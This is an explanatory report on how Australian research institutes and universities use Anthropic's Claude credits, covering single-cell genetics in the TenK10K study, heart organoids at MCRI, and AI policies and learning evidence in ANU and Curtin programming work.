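Researchers can test a variant directly by attaching a short stretch of DNA containing each version of it to a test gene and measuring the gene's activity. The Broad Institute's *Scientists sharpen genetic maps to help pinpoint DNA changes* reports a test of more than 220,000 disease-associated variants in five cell types. About 13,000, or 6%, changed the test gene's activity. This method can miss some effects because it takes the DNA out of its normal place in the genome. It also does not identify the gene that the variant controls in a person.

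### Measuring gene activity one cell at a time

Researchers measure a gene's activity by counting its RNA copies. The older method counts the RNA from a whole blood or tissue sample at once, which is cheap but combines the counts from many types of cell.

In single-cell sequencing, a machine puts each cell into its own droplet with a bead that carries a short DNA barcode. The barcode becomes attached to copies of that cell's RNA. A sequencing machine then reads all the copies together, and software uses the barcodes to sort them by cell. The pattern of active genes shows whether a cell is, for example, a T cell, which attacks infected cells, or a monocyte, which swallows microbes.

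The machine captures only some of each cell's RNA, so many active genes have a count of zero. Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging over all of one person's cells of the same type. Or they can fit a statistical model to each cell's count, which preserves differences between the cells but takes more computing power, according to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*. TenK10K's researchers chose the second approach.

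### An example of a variant that acts in one cell type

Suppose a variant near a gene has two versions, A and G, and 30% of the copies in the population are G. Researchers sequence 1,000 people and count the gene's RNA in their blood cells. Monocytes make up 10% of the cells. The last three columns show the average number of RNA molecules per cell.

| Copies of G | People | Monocytes | Other immune cells | All cells mixed |
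|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 420 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 90 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

In monocytes, each copy of G adds one RNA molecule per cell, so people with one copy have 50% more than people with none. In the mixed sample, each copy adds only 0.1 molecules per cell, so the first copy adds 5%. The number of people a study needs rises with the square of the reduction in the effect. Because the effect is 10 times smaller in mixed blood, researchers would need about 100 times as many people to find it there, if people varied equally in both measurements.

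The gene CD52, for example, is active in all white blood cells. An early single-cell study of 23 people found that a variant changed the gene's activity only in monocytes, according to *The Power of Single-Cell RNA Sequencing in eQTL Discovery*.

Even if a variant changes a gene's activity in only one type of cell, a drug that blocks the gene's protein will usually block it wherever cells make it, so the drug could still have many side effects. In the invented CD52 example, the gene is equally active in the other immune cells of people without G. A team would need to find out what CD52 does in those cells before choosing it as a target.

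### Matching gene activity with disease

Suppose a separate GWAS finds that each copy of G raises the odds of a bowel disease by 10%. One explanation is that G makes the gene more active in monocytes and that the extra activity causes the disease. If so, a drug that lowers the activity might help.

The link could also be a coincidence. People who inherit G may usually inherit another variant in the same block that affects a second gene, and the second gene may cause the disease. To check this, researchers compare the results for all the variants in the block. If the same variant probably explains both the first gene's activity and the disease risk, they say the two signals colocalise.

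Mendelian randomisation then estimates how much the gene's activity changes the risk. It relies on people receiving their genetic variants more or less at random at conception. Disease cannot change a person's inherited DNA, and lifestyle has little influence on which variants they inherit, so comparing people with different variants works somewhat like a randomised trial.

In the example, one extra RNA molecule per monocyte goes with 10% higher odds of disease. If the gene is responsible, an unrelated variant that adds half a molecule should raise the odds by about 5%. If the second variant has no effect on the disease, the first may act through a different gene.

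A commentary on TenK10K, *Getting closer to understanding mechanisms behind GWAS signals*, warns that many matches from Mendelian randomisation are probably false positives caused by neighbouring genes. It recommends adding a colocalisation test, which would leave fewer but more reliable matches. It also notes that many variants act in several cell types at once, so the method may find the right gene without showing which cell type causes the disease.

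### The TenK10K study

TenK10K aims to measure 50 million cells from 10,000 people. Garvan and the American sequencing company Illumina started it with AUD 27 million, according to Science in Public's *$27 million to map 50 million human cells*. That is nine times the total value of Anthropic's credits for the four institutions.

The first phase is about a fifth of the planned size but much larger than its predecessor, OneK1K. *Integrating Single‐Cell Transcriptome‐Wide Mendelian Randomization and Differentially Expressed Gene Analyses* gives OneK1K's size, and *Harnessing single-cell omics for farmed animal improvement and human health* gives its disease results.

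| Study | People | Immune cells | Cell types | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneK1K | 982 | 1.27 million | 14 | 19% of 26,597 variant effects matched seven autoimmune diseases |
| TenK10K, gene activity | 1,925 | More than 5 million | 28 | Common variants probably affect 83% of the 21,404 genes tested |
| TenK10K, DNA packing | 1,042 | 3.5 million | 28 | 60% of variant effects were specific to a cell type |

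*Rare and common genetic variants shape single-cell immune gene expression* (Cuomo, Spenceley and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs that rare variants affect 47% of the genes. About half of the effects appeared in only one or a few cell types. This is good evidence for studying cells separately, because a mixed sample would weaken such effects, as in the example.

In *Genetic variants shape single-cell chromatin accessibility and disease risk*, Xue, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured which regions of DNA were open in each cell. Cells pack much of their DNA tightly around proteins, and a control region usually has to be open before it can switch a gene on. If a variant opens or closes a region, that suggests how the variant might change a gene's activity.

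At a conference in March, the team reported that including these measurements produced 10% to 30% more matches with diseases and blood traits than gene activity alone. *TenK10K multiome project* (Xue, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a variant that opened or closed the control region of IRGM, an immune gene, in one type of experienced T cell but not in T cells that had not yet encountered an infection. A researcher testing this variant would now know which cells to use.

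The third paper covers repetitive DNA, which standard analyses often leave out. Xinhua's *Researchers in Australia map genetic links to 16 diseases* (2026) reports that the three papers together link nearly 1,500 genes to 16 diseases, including cancer, immune disorders and neurological disorders. The article's total of more than 9 million cells roughly equals the two large data sets combined.

A related TenK10K study, *Single-cell genetics identifies cell type-specific causal mechanisms in complex traits and diseases*, used Mendelian randomisation to connect 8,672 genes with 53 diseases. That is about 40% of all the genes in the activity study, far too many to be a useful list of drug targets. Many may have real but tiny effects, and others are probably false positives of the kind the commentary describes. The shorter list of about 1,500 genes is a more practical starting point.

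Still, in a later version of the study, *Single-cell genetics identifies cell type-specific causal associations between complex traits and diseases*, Henry, Senabouth and colleagues (2026) found that an analysis of mixed blood samples would have missed about 61% of their links between genes and traits. The mixed-sample data came from some 32,000 people, around 16 times as many as in TenK10K.

Everyone in the gene activity study has European ancestry, so some variants that matter in other populations will be missing. Cuomo and colleagues also had no independent data set of similar size in which to check their results, and the effects that stand out in a first study tend to be overestimates.

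TenK10K's biggest limitation for choosing drug targets is that it contains only blood cells. These are a sensible choice for immune diseases, but many diseases begin in other organs. *Design and interpretation of eQTL-GWAS colocalisation studies* found that variants for heart and blood vessel diseases matched gene activity more often in arteries and blood than in other tissues. For bowel disease, *Cell-type-resolved genetic variation shapes inflammatory bowel disease risk* therefore used samples from the intestine as well as blood. It included 421 people, fewer than a quarter of TenK10K's number, and identified likely genes at more than half of the known risk regions.

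Powell's group studies more than blood, and it runs laboratory experiments as well as computer analyses. It uses genome editing and tests on cells to check its statistical findings, according to Garvan Institute's *Professor Joseph Powell*. It also grows "villages" of stem cells, in which cells from many donors grow in one dish under the same conditions. Open Targets (2026), which runs a public database of evidence on drug targets, published an account in which one of Powell's doctoral students describes an internship spent combining the two kinds of data.

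### The claim about 40% of genetic factors

Powell told Anthropic that his team had identified the specific mechanisms by which about 40% of all genetic factors in disease act in individual cells. The figure does not appear in the abstracts of the TenK10K studies, so this report relies on his interview for it.

Several published percentages are close to 40% but don't measure the share of genetic factors behind disease. The 8,672 genes in the Mendelian randomisation study are about 40% of the genes tested. *Federated single-cell QTL meta-analysis reveals novel disease mechanisms* (2026), which Powell co-wrote, gives 42% as the share of variant effects that an older study of mixed blood had not detected.

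The claim's meaning also depends on two terms Powell did not define. "Genetic factors" could mean single variants, regions of the genome or shares of inherited risk. A "mechanism" could be a statistical match between a variant and a gene, or a chain of events confirmed by experiment. If he meant statistical matches for diseases that involve the immune system, 40% is plausible, since the bowel disease study exceeded that figure. If he meant experimentally confirmed mechanisms for all diseases, 40% would be extraordinary, and blood cells alone could not support it.

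He also spoke of cells from "tens of thousands of people", which is more than the published study covers. The first phase of TenK10K covers 1,925 people, and the finished project would cover 10,000. His group may have other data sets.

### Growing heart tissue from a patient's cells

Surgeons rarely have a reason to remove living heart muscle from a child, so MCRI's researchers grow it from stem cells to study it directly. They start with ordinary cells, usually from blood or skin, and switch on a few genes that return the cells to a state in which they can become almost any type of cell. Shinya Yamanaka, who won a Nobel Prize for this method, works at the Gladstone Institutes, MCRI's American partner.

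The researchers then add a series of chemical signals that imitate those in a developing embryo. Within a few weeks the cells turn into heart muscle and start to beat. The team can combine them with supporting cells to form an organoid, a three-dimensional piece of tissue about the size of a chia seed. Because the cells keep the patient's DNA, the organoid carries any variant that caused the disease.

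Researchers can use genome editing to correct the variant in some of the stem cells. The heart tissue grown from the edited and unedited cells then differs only in that variant. If the tissue with the variant beats weakly and the corrected tissue beats normally, the variant is very likely the cause.

To find candidate targets, researchers compare the RNA and proteins in the two sets of tissue. They can find hundreds of differences, many of which will be consequences of the disease rather than causes. For example, a failing heart cell may make more of a protective protein, and a drug that blocked it would make the disease worse. Researchers therefore have to lower or raise the activity of each candidate and see whether the tissue recovers. They can also test a large collection of drugs directly, without first looking for a target. MCRI's *Heart Disease* lists both new compounds and existing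 drugs as possible treatments for heart muscle diseases.

### Results from the heart tissue

The main problem with heart cells grown from stem cells is that they stay immature, like those of a fetus, so they are a poor model for diseases that appear later in life. In a 2025 study in Nature Cardiovascular Research, scientists at QIMR Berghofer, a medical research institute in Brisbane, worked on this problem with MCRI and the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne. They activated two biological pathways that imitate the effects of exercise, and the cells became more like adult heart muscle, according to QIMR Berghofer's *Lab-grown ‘tiny hearts’ bring hope for children and adults*.

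The team then modelled diseases caused by variants in three genes. Two, the genes for the ryanodine receptor and calsequestrin, help control the calcium that makes heart cells contract. The third, desmoplakin, helps hold neighbouring cells together. Organoids with a faulty desmoplakin gene developed scars and pumped less effectively, as patients' hearts do. A drug called a BET inhibitor improved the organoids' function.

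This is a good demonstration of the method because the researchers reproduced a disease that had been hard to study and then partly reversed its effects. It is much weaker evidence for a treatment, because BET proteins help switch on many genes in many organs, and an organoid has no liver, immune system or circulation in which side effects could appear. In its announcement, QIMR Berghofer also gave no figure for the improvement.

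MCRI has since extended the approach to heart valves. In 2026 its researchers made valve tissue from stem cells and exposed it to inflammatory proteins linked to rheumatic heart disease. The tissue became stiffer and showed signs typical of diseased human valves, according to MCRI's *Advancing heart valve disease treatments*. The team can now test drugs that might prevent this damage. No current treatment reverses it, and children with replacement valves often need more operations as they grow.

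The partnership with Gladstone, called Decoding Broken Hearts, began in 2024. MCRI contributes heart tissue and can produce thousands of pieces a week. Gladstone contributes AI systems that analyse the resulting data, look for the causes of disease and predict how individual patients might respond to a therapy. MCRI's *Decoding Broken Hearts project* lists the programme as active and explains its aims and methods but reports no findings, so the organoid study is better evidence of what MCRI's heart tissue can do.

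Gladstone's involvement will also make Claude's contribution harder to judge. The programme used AI before Anthropic's award, and MCRI has not explained how Claude would fit with the existing systems. Claude is probably most useful for work with text and code, while more specialised models analyse images and gene activity.

### What Claude can do

Powell said his team uses Claude to turn its findings into experiments and to design treatments for the targets it has discovered. Researchers at MCRI face the same kinds of tasks.

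| Task | Possible work for Claude | Work for a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Writing analysis code | Write and test programs that count RNA or measure heartbeats in a video | Collect blood and grow tissue |
| Joining data sets | Match gene activity with disease studies and drug databases | Edit a variant in living cells to confirm its effect |
| Searching the literature | Find earlier experiments, side effects and failed trials for each gene | Repeat experiments that look unreliable |
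| Ranking candidates | Propose an order, with reasons and sources | Test whether the best candidates restore the cells' function |

Powell's data run to hundreds of terabytes, so it makes far more sense for Claude to write programs that ordinary computers run on the data than to read it all itself. Even 100 terabytes stored as text would come to about 25 trillion tokens. At the list price in the earlier pricing example, reading them once with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost around USD 100 million, nearly 50 times the whole Australian award.

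Searching the literature is much cheaper. If Claude read ten papers on each of the 1,500 genes in the TenK10K papers, at 125,000 tokens per paper, the input would cost USD 7,500, or about AUD 11,000. At half an hour per paper, a person would need more than four years of full-time work.

A small mistake in joining data sets can reverse the result. In the earlier example, each copy of G raised the odds of disease. Another study might report the same result as the effect of A, which lowers the odds. If Claude's program did not account for this, high gene activity would appear to protect people, and the team would look for a drug that raises it further. A good program compares the letters in both files before combining them. The team should also test it on genes whose effects are already known.

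A second common mistake is mixing versions of the reference genome, which place the same variant at different positions. TenK10K's researchers used GRCh38, while many older disease studies used its predecessor. This error is easier to notice because most variants won't match.

Claude might save the most laboratory work by ranking candidate genes. Suppose MCRI has 200 candidates, five of which would make good targets, and an experiment that detects a good target 80% of the time and gives a false positive for 5% of the others.

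| Genes tested | Good targets included | Good targets found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| The 50 that Claude ranks highest | 4 | 3 | 2 |

With Claude's ranking, the team would run a quarter of the experiments, and most of the positive results would be genuine. But it would find one fewer good target, because Claude left one out of the top 50 and the experiment sometimes misses another. MCRI may not want to accept that loss in its first round of tests. Testing all 200 genes, with ten pieces of diseased tissue and ten of corrected tissue for each, would require 4,000 pieces, which the institute could produce in a week or two. Claude's ranking would be more useful in the next stage, when each candidate needs months of further work.

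### How to test Claude's rankings

Claude would have to do better than existing methods to justify its cost. Open Targets already collects genetic, laboratory and drug evidence and scores the link between each target and disease, so its ranking is a natural baseline for both institutes.

The easiest test would be whether Claude ranks the targets of successful drugs above those of failed ones. To keep Claude from answering from memory, researchers should use only trials that ended after the model's training, and compare its rankings with Open Targets scores from before the results came out.

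MCRI could run a better test with its heart tissue. It could select 50 genes from Claude's list, 50 from the Open Targets list and 50 at random from the remaining candidates, then mix them so that laboratory staff did not know each gene's source. The team would then count how many genes from each group improved the tissue. It should also note any genes on both lists, since those would not show an advantage for either method.

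A ranking depends heavily on the strength of the evidence for each gene, which language models had difficulty grading in the tests on genetic variants. A much-studied gene might also rank highly just because more people have written about it, even though a new drug target is often more valuable if few researchers have noticed it.

### How genetic evidence changes the odds

About 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. Many fail because the developers chose the wrong target, according to *Illuminating the Dark Genome to Accelerate Novel Therapeutic Discoveries* by Schoenfelder and Skidmore. Powell's data could therefore be valuable even if they make no other part of drug development faster.

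Henry and colleagues compared the links they found between genes and diseases with records of past drug programmes. A programme was 3.3 times more likely to have reached approval if their results supported its combination of target and disease. In an earlier version of the study, which covered fewer diseases, the figure was three. Both estimates use the same blood samples, so neither independently confirms the other.

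If drugs without this support succeed 10% of the time, a 3.3-fold increase would bring the rate to 33%, and about two out of three drugs would still fail. The estimate comes from past programmes, in which drugs for immune diseases may have succeeded more often for other reasons. A study of immune cells would probably support many of those drugs' targets, which could inflate the estimate. A stronger test would list the supported targets now and follow new programmes until their trials end.

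A drug can also fail even when genetic evidence supports its target. A variant changes a gene's activity slightly from before birth, whereas a drug changes it strongly, often after years of illness, when the damage may be permanent. The drug may also fail to reach the right cells, or may harm other organs.

Sarah Kummerfeld, Garvan's chief scientific officer, expects AI to help with some of these later steps. She told Anthropic that a language model could identify a target and that tools for predicting protein structure could then help researchers design an antibody against it. When she worked on such predictions 25 years ago, they were about 60% accurate. They are now so accurate that researchers often don't need an experiment to determine a protein's structure. But these tools are separate from Claude, and the credits pay only for Claude.

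### Powell's forecast

Powell told Anthropic he was confident that effective treatments would exist for "the vast majority of diseases that affect society today" by the time his son, now in primary school, is an adult. Australian children usually attend primary school from age five to 12, so his son should turn 18 between about 2032 and 2039.

A new drug commonly takes 10 to 15 years to go from the choice of a target to approval. Claude can shorten the search for a target and the analysis of experiments. Clinical trials are harder to speed up, because doctors have to recruit patients and then wait to see whether they improve or have side effects, which can take years if the disease develops slowly.

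The failure rate is an even bigger obstacle. To have a 90% chance of at least one approved drug for a disease, developers would need to start trials of 22 drugs if each had a 10% chance of success, or six if each had genetic support and a 33% chance. For the 16 diseases in the TenK10K papers, this comes to 352 drugs at the ordinary success rate and 96 at the higher one. These figures assume that the drugs succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic if several of them act on the same target.

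Nearly 100 well-supported drugs for 16 diseases is an ambitious but conceivable number for the world's pharmaceutical industry. But Powell's forecast covers far more than 16 diseases, and an approved treatment is not necessarily effective for most patients. For the forecast to come true, drug development would have to become much faster and succeed much more often, and neither TenK10K nor Anthropic's credits have yet been shown to make that happen.

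The quickest progress will probably come from existing drugs. Powell said that some of the mechanisms his group has found already have treatments on the market, though the vast majority do not. If one of those drugs also suited a second disease, developers would already know much about its safety and could start with trials in patients. MCRI's tests of existing drugs on heart tissue could similarly speed up the search for children's treatments, although a drug approved for adults would still need trials in children to establish a safe dose.

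## Teaching programming and supporting researchers

The remaining two projects support people who write code. ANU's School of Computing gives Claude to students in several courses, and the Curtin Institute for Data Science plans to use it when helping academics in other fields. Experiments suggest that people who let AI write their code learn less, while those who ask it for explanations may learn about as much as people who work alone. ANU's first-year course partly guards against this with tests that students take without AI, but its new course on agents has none. Curtin does not appear to have published anything about its project.

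### ANU's courses

TechLauncher teams were the first to use Claude, in the first semester of 2026. ANU gives every team access to the Claude API, though its guidelines also list tools from Google, OpenAI and GitHub. Teams must credit AI's contributions in their documentation and take responsibility for all the code they submit.

Three more courses were due to start using the credits in the second semester, which ran from 27 July to 30 October. The table compares them with COMP1140, a course in the same school with a much stricter policy. The details for COMP4130 are from the first semester, before its planned switch to Claude.

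| Course | Subject | Use of AI | Marks from supervised tests without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMP1730 | Programming for beginners | Part of the course | 65% |
| COMP4130 | Software quality | Encouraged | None |
| COMP4020 | Building web applications with agents | Required | None |
| COMP1140 | Introductory programming, advanced version | Banned in tests and classes, discouraged elsewhere | 70% |

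COMP1730 introduces students to Python and language models in the same week. Later they learn to break a large problem into smaller ones and to test and debug the results. Dan Andrews, apparently the same bioinformatician who leads the rare disease project, convenes the course. Claude does not appear on ANU's class page, so the only evidence that the course uses the credits is Potanin's April statement.

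COMP4130 already had an assignment, worth 30% of the marks, in which students used a language model to write unit tests, short programs that each check one part of a larger program. ANU allowed them to use the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The exercise teaches judgement well because an AI-written test can pass while checking the wrong thing. Suppose a shop promises free postage on orders of $50 or more, but its program charges postage on an order of exactly $50. A model given only the program may write a test that passes when postage is charged, and the student will notice the mistake only by comparing the test with the shop's promise.

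The new web prototyping course is COMP4020, Agentic Coding Studio. Ben Swift, who runs it, proposed it around September 2025, before the partnership, according to his blog series *The road to COMP4020* (2026). Most weeks, students build a small web application and bring it to a group of about 20, who try it out and discuss it. Swift borrowed this format, the studio crit, from art schools, according to his course overview, *COMP4020* (2026). He argued there that when agents make code easy to produce, the important skill is knowing whether a program is worth producing. One weekly brief on ANU's course website, *COMP4020 Agentic Coding Studio*, has students make a musical instrument. An agent can program a synthesiser but cannot hear it, so the students have to judge the sound themselves.

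Final projects for COMP4020 were due on 9 November. Neither Swift nor the school appears to have published an account of how the semester went.

### Sharing the credits

Swift wrote in April that he and Potanin had received the AUD 500,000 as API credits, so ANU's "donation" was not cash. He called it a "no-strings-attached gift" and said it was for COMP4020, but the school planned to spread it over several courses.

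The amount seems large enough for both. If Swift's 200 or so students shared all of it, each would get AUD 2,500, enough for about 2,450 hours of light programming at Anthropic's example rate. ANU expects a student to spend 130 hours on the whole course, but the later weeks cover running several agents at once, which uses credits much faster.

To share the credits fairly, Swift designed a server that would relay students' requests to Anthropic. Each student would get a personal key and a quota, probably weekly, and the server would refuse requests once the quota was used up. It would also record every request and suspend any key that a student accidentally pasted into a prompt. Swift had not decided what to do about a student who ran out of tokens at 11 pm the night before a deadline. He wanted to allow rare exceptions but also wanted students to learn that tokens are limited.

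### The school's reasons

Potanin's main reason was fairness. He said the credits would let every student use these tools "regardless of their personal financial circumstances". This is a good argument for any course that requires an agent, since students would otherwise have to pay for one or use a weaker free version. Before the credits arrived, Swift's fallback was to run open-weight models on the university's computers.

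Equal access does not guarantee equal learning, though. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option to request simulated AI help, and finally without it again. Participants used more help when it was cheaper, and those who requested it did worse in the final stage. Because they chose whether to ask, some of the difference may reflect who needed help. If weaker students rely on Claude most, free access could widen the gap in what students can do by themselves.

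The school also wants to prepare students for jobs in which agents write much of the code. Its director, Antony Hosking, told ANU that there had "never been a better time to learn the fundamentals of computing", because students need them to use the new tools successfully. For example, students will not know to ask for a faster method if they have never heard of it. An exercise at Brown University in the United States illustrates this. Students there compared programs for running tournaments that an AI tool had written, some from prompts that drew only on a first course in computer science and others from prompts that drew on more advanced knowledge.

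Some of Hosking's colleagues are stricter about putting the fundamentals first. In COMP1140, ANU discourages students from using language models even to explain or debug code, and wants them to talk to classmates and staff instead. A third course, on software construction, allows AI if students cite it and hand in their prompts. ANU leaves these decisions to teachers and asks them to choose a rule for each assessment. A student could therefore move from COMP1730, which teaches prompting, to a course that bans it in class.

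### Anthropic's trial of learning with AI

Anthropic itself has supplied some of the best evidence against giving students unrestricted AI help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers learned Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes to write two programs, a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran and a program that fetched records and handled missing ones.

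Half of the developers could ask a chat assistant for help. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could see their code and write the full solution on request. The others had instructions and examples but no AI. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. This gap of 17 percentage points means the AI group scored about a quarter lower, though Anthropic described its score as "17% lower". The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

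Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How participants used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
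| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the developers who had no AI. Asking AI for explanations therefore seems compatible with learning, even when AI also writes the code. But the participants chose their own approach, and curious or able people may ask more questions and do better in quizzes. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

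The developers without AI made more mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these mistakes taught them to find errors. If so, an agent such as Claude Code could harm learning more than the chat assistant did, because it corrects many errors before the student sees them.

Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, so the trial doesn't show what they would remember weeks later, which is an important limit when judging a university course. The organisers had also encouraged them to work fast, which makes it tempting to let AI do everything. Students under deadline pressure may behave the same way.

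### Beginners and project teams

Anthropic called its participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They already knew Python and only had to learn a new library. A first-year student in COMP1730 is learning the language, the basic concepts and the AI tool at the same time, and is much less able to tell whether the AI's code is right. But the student has 12 weeks, a tutor and several tests, so one session with AI matters less.

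A much larger observational study also suggests that experience matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but there was no such pattern among users on the rosters of two major international contests. One explanation is that strong programmers use AI to practise more effectively while others use it to avoid practising. Another is that the contests, which prohibit AI, select people who have learned to program without it.

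These findings support different rules for beginners and project teams. A beginner's program has little value except as practice, so the student gains nothing if Claude writes it. A TechLauncher team is supposed to produce useful software, and its members can usually read the code Claude writes. The danger is that one member directs the agent and the others never look at the code. A tutor can check for this by asking each member to explain code that someone else submitted.

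### When to allow Claude and how to assess

A course could have beginners try each exercise alone before they ask Claude, and then limit Claude to hints and explanations. Claude Code has a learning mode for this purpose. The restriction would be hard to enforce at home, where students can use other tools, so supervised assessment matters more than Claude's settings.

COMP1730 has supervised tests, but students may be able to pass with low marks in them. Homework and the project are worth 35% of the marks, and ANU's usual pass mark is 50%. A student who got full marks for the homework and project with Claude's help would need only 15 of the remaining 65 marks, or 23%, to pass. COMP1140 students must get at least 40% in the final exam, but COMP1730's class page lists no such minimum.

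ANU has two other safeguards in COMP1730. Students must discuss the project with their tutor in a viva, or oral examination, and staff can call one for any other submitted work. Staff may also treat a large difference between a student's homework and exam marks as suspected misconduct. Such a difference is good evidence that the student has not learned the material, though it doesn't prove cheating, because the course allows AI.

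COMP1140 ties the interview more closely to the code by multiplying the two marks. A project with 90% for the code and 50% for the interview would get 45%. A beginner who submits an excellent program but cannot explain it would therefore get a low mark. An anxious student who understands the program but interviews just as badly would get the same mark, so tutors need to ask specific questions about the code.

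Swift had a different aim for COMP4020. In his post on assessment, *COMP4020* (2026), he wrote that he wanted to assess students' judgement, including when to let an agent run, when to intervene and when to start again, rather than produce students who can code without AI. He planned to collect the complete logs of students' sessions with Claude Code. A log with one prompt and one response would show that the student had let the agent do everything, and a student's account of a difficult decision could be checked against the log.

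His April plan also included two videos for each assignment, but the later class page asks more generally for "evidence of process". In the weekly crits, ANU gives one mark for the prototype and one for the discussion, where students explain how the agent produced it. Assignment 2 repeats the format of the first, a website without a server or database, so that the results will show the effect of five more weeks of practice. This is a sensible way to see progress, although students might improve just because they have done this kind of assignment before.

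The course has no exam, so a student could do well and still be unable to find an error that Claude misses. Swift devoted a lecture to this problem. He calls it "cognitive debt", meaning that the agent's program passes its checks but the student no longer understands it. A short supervised exercise would test for this directly, for example by giving students half an hour to find three hidden errors in a small program without AI.

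Logs of Claude use cannot replace such a test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data show how people apply the skills they have but not whether they are gaining new ones. A student's token count could reflect either curiosity or dependence.

ANU could measure the effect of Claude in COMP1730 by randomly assigning lab groups. Half the groups would use Claude only for explanations until the mid-term test, while the other half used it freely. After the test, everyone would have the same access. By a common rule of thumb, each half needs about 16/d² students, where d is the expected effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect as large as the one in Anthropic's trial, 0.74, would take about 29 students per half. Detecting an effect a third as large would take more than 250 per half, which only a large course could supply.

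### The Curtin Institute for Data Science

Many academics who need software are not programmers. At ANU, Swift planned a separate studio where academics would learn to use Claude Code for their teaching and research. Curtin University has an institute that does software work for academics.

The Curtin Institute for Data Science opened in 2016 and has completed more than 180 projects, or about 18 a year. Its staff include data scientists, data engineers and more than ten research software developers. Researchers can arrive with only a question, and the staff look at the data, agree on the scope and budget, help find funding, and build the software with them. The institute also works for companies and government bodies, and trains university staff and students in basic programming.

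In 2021, before the partnership, the institute helped astronomers with a survey searching for pulsars, dense stars that send out regular pulses of radio waves. The survey had about 100,000 possible detections, far too many for people to inspect closely. The institute's staff built a web application that used machine learning to reduce them to around 4,500 and let the astronomers rank those.

The only public description of what Claude will do at Curtin is one sentence from Anthropic, which says the institute will use it in research projects and to "scale their collaboration with academics". Neither organisation appears to have said which academics will get credits. The institute's website describes many projects but doesn't mention Claude or Anthropic.

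The most likely use is to save developers' time. With Claude Code, a developer could build the first version of an application like the astronomers' much faster and take on more requests. Claude could also help researchers in law and the humanities directly, because much of their data is text.

Suppose a legal scholar wants to know how often courts have cited a certain principle in 10,000 judgments of 10,000 tokens each. Having Claude Opus 5.5 read them would cost USD 400, and a 300-token answer for each would add USD 60. The batch discount would halve the total to USD 230, or about AUD 330. A research assistant who spent 15 minutes on each judgment would need 2,500 hours.

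Mistakes in this kind of work can look like findings. If Claude misread 5% of the judgments at random, the trend would change little. But if most of the mistakes were in older judgments, which use different language, the scholar might report a change in the law that never happened. To check for this, a lawyer could read a random sample from each decade and compare their answers with Claude's. The institute's staff know how to design such a check, which is a good reason to offer Claude through them instead of giving every academic an account.

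### Garvan's wider use of Claude

Anthropic says the Garvan Institute uses Claude beyond its two funded genetics projects, across research, operations and administration, and that more than 20 of its software engineers and data scientists work with agentic tools. Anthropic has not said whether Garvan pays for this wider use or how much time it saves.

Sarah Kummerfeld, the chief scientific officer, said PhD students used to spend a long time writing every line of code themselves. Now they are "becoming managers" of teams of agents and can spend more time on hypotheses. She does not expect the workforce to shrink, and thinks people in more menial roles will move to higher-level work. She also said Claude lets one person draw on knowledge from many fields outside their own.

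MacArthur has used Claude Code to build data visualisation portals and make sense of complex data sets. He argued that heads of laboratories can benefit most from agents because they have deep experience in designing research questions and interpreting complex results. PhD students are therefore in a weaker position, since they are still gaining that experience. They also have the most to lose if agents make all the instructive mistakes for them, as the Trio trial suggests. A biologist who uses Claude to work in an unfamiliar field is least likely to notice when Claude is wrong.

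For some researchers, losing the chance to learn matters little. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped consultants without technical training do data science tasks. The consultants did not keep their new abilities once they lost access to AI, and Wiles and colleagues compared the tool to an "exoskeleton". This kind of help may be enough for a historian at Curtin who needs one analysis, provided that a specialist checks the result, but a future bioinformatician at Garvan needs to be able to work without AI.

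### Whether AI speeds up research programming

AI's measured effects on programming speed vary widely, and most of the results come from commercial software. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which developers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished a task 55.5% faster than those without it. A study by Cui and colleagues found that developers at large companies produced 26.8% more with AI suggestions, on measures such as the number of code changes they submitted. Shen and Tamkin's own participants were not significantly faster with AI.

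Anthropic suggested that AI may speed up work that people already know how to do and help less when they are learning something new. Research programming involves both: a bioinformatician may reformat the same kind of file every week, which Claude can do quickly, and then need an unfamiliar statistical method whose results take days to check. These studies also used earlier tools than today's agents, which can do far more of the routine work on their own.

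Usage data cover newer tools but are weaker evidence of how the tools affect speed. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated, based on what similar freelance jobs pay, that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%. This suggests that people are giving Claude more ambitious work. The estimate does not show how long the work would have taken without Claude or whether the results were correct.

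Curtin's institute is unusually well placed to find out, because its developers do similar tasks for many researchers. They could divide each project into tasks, estimate the hours for each, and randomly choose which ones to do with Claude. They would also have to count the time they spend reviewing and repairing Claude's code, and any errors that the researchers report in the following months. Even 100 tasks would give Curtin a much better estimate for research software than the commercial studies can.

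## Protecting patient data and relying on one supplier

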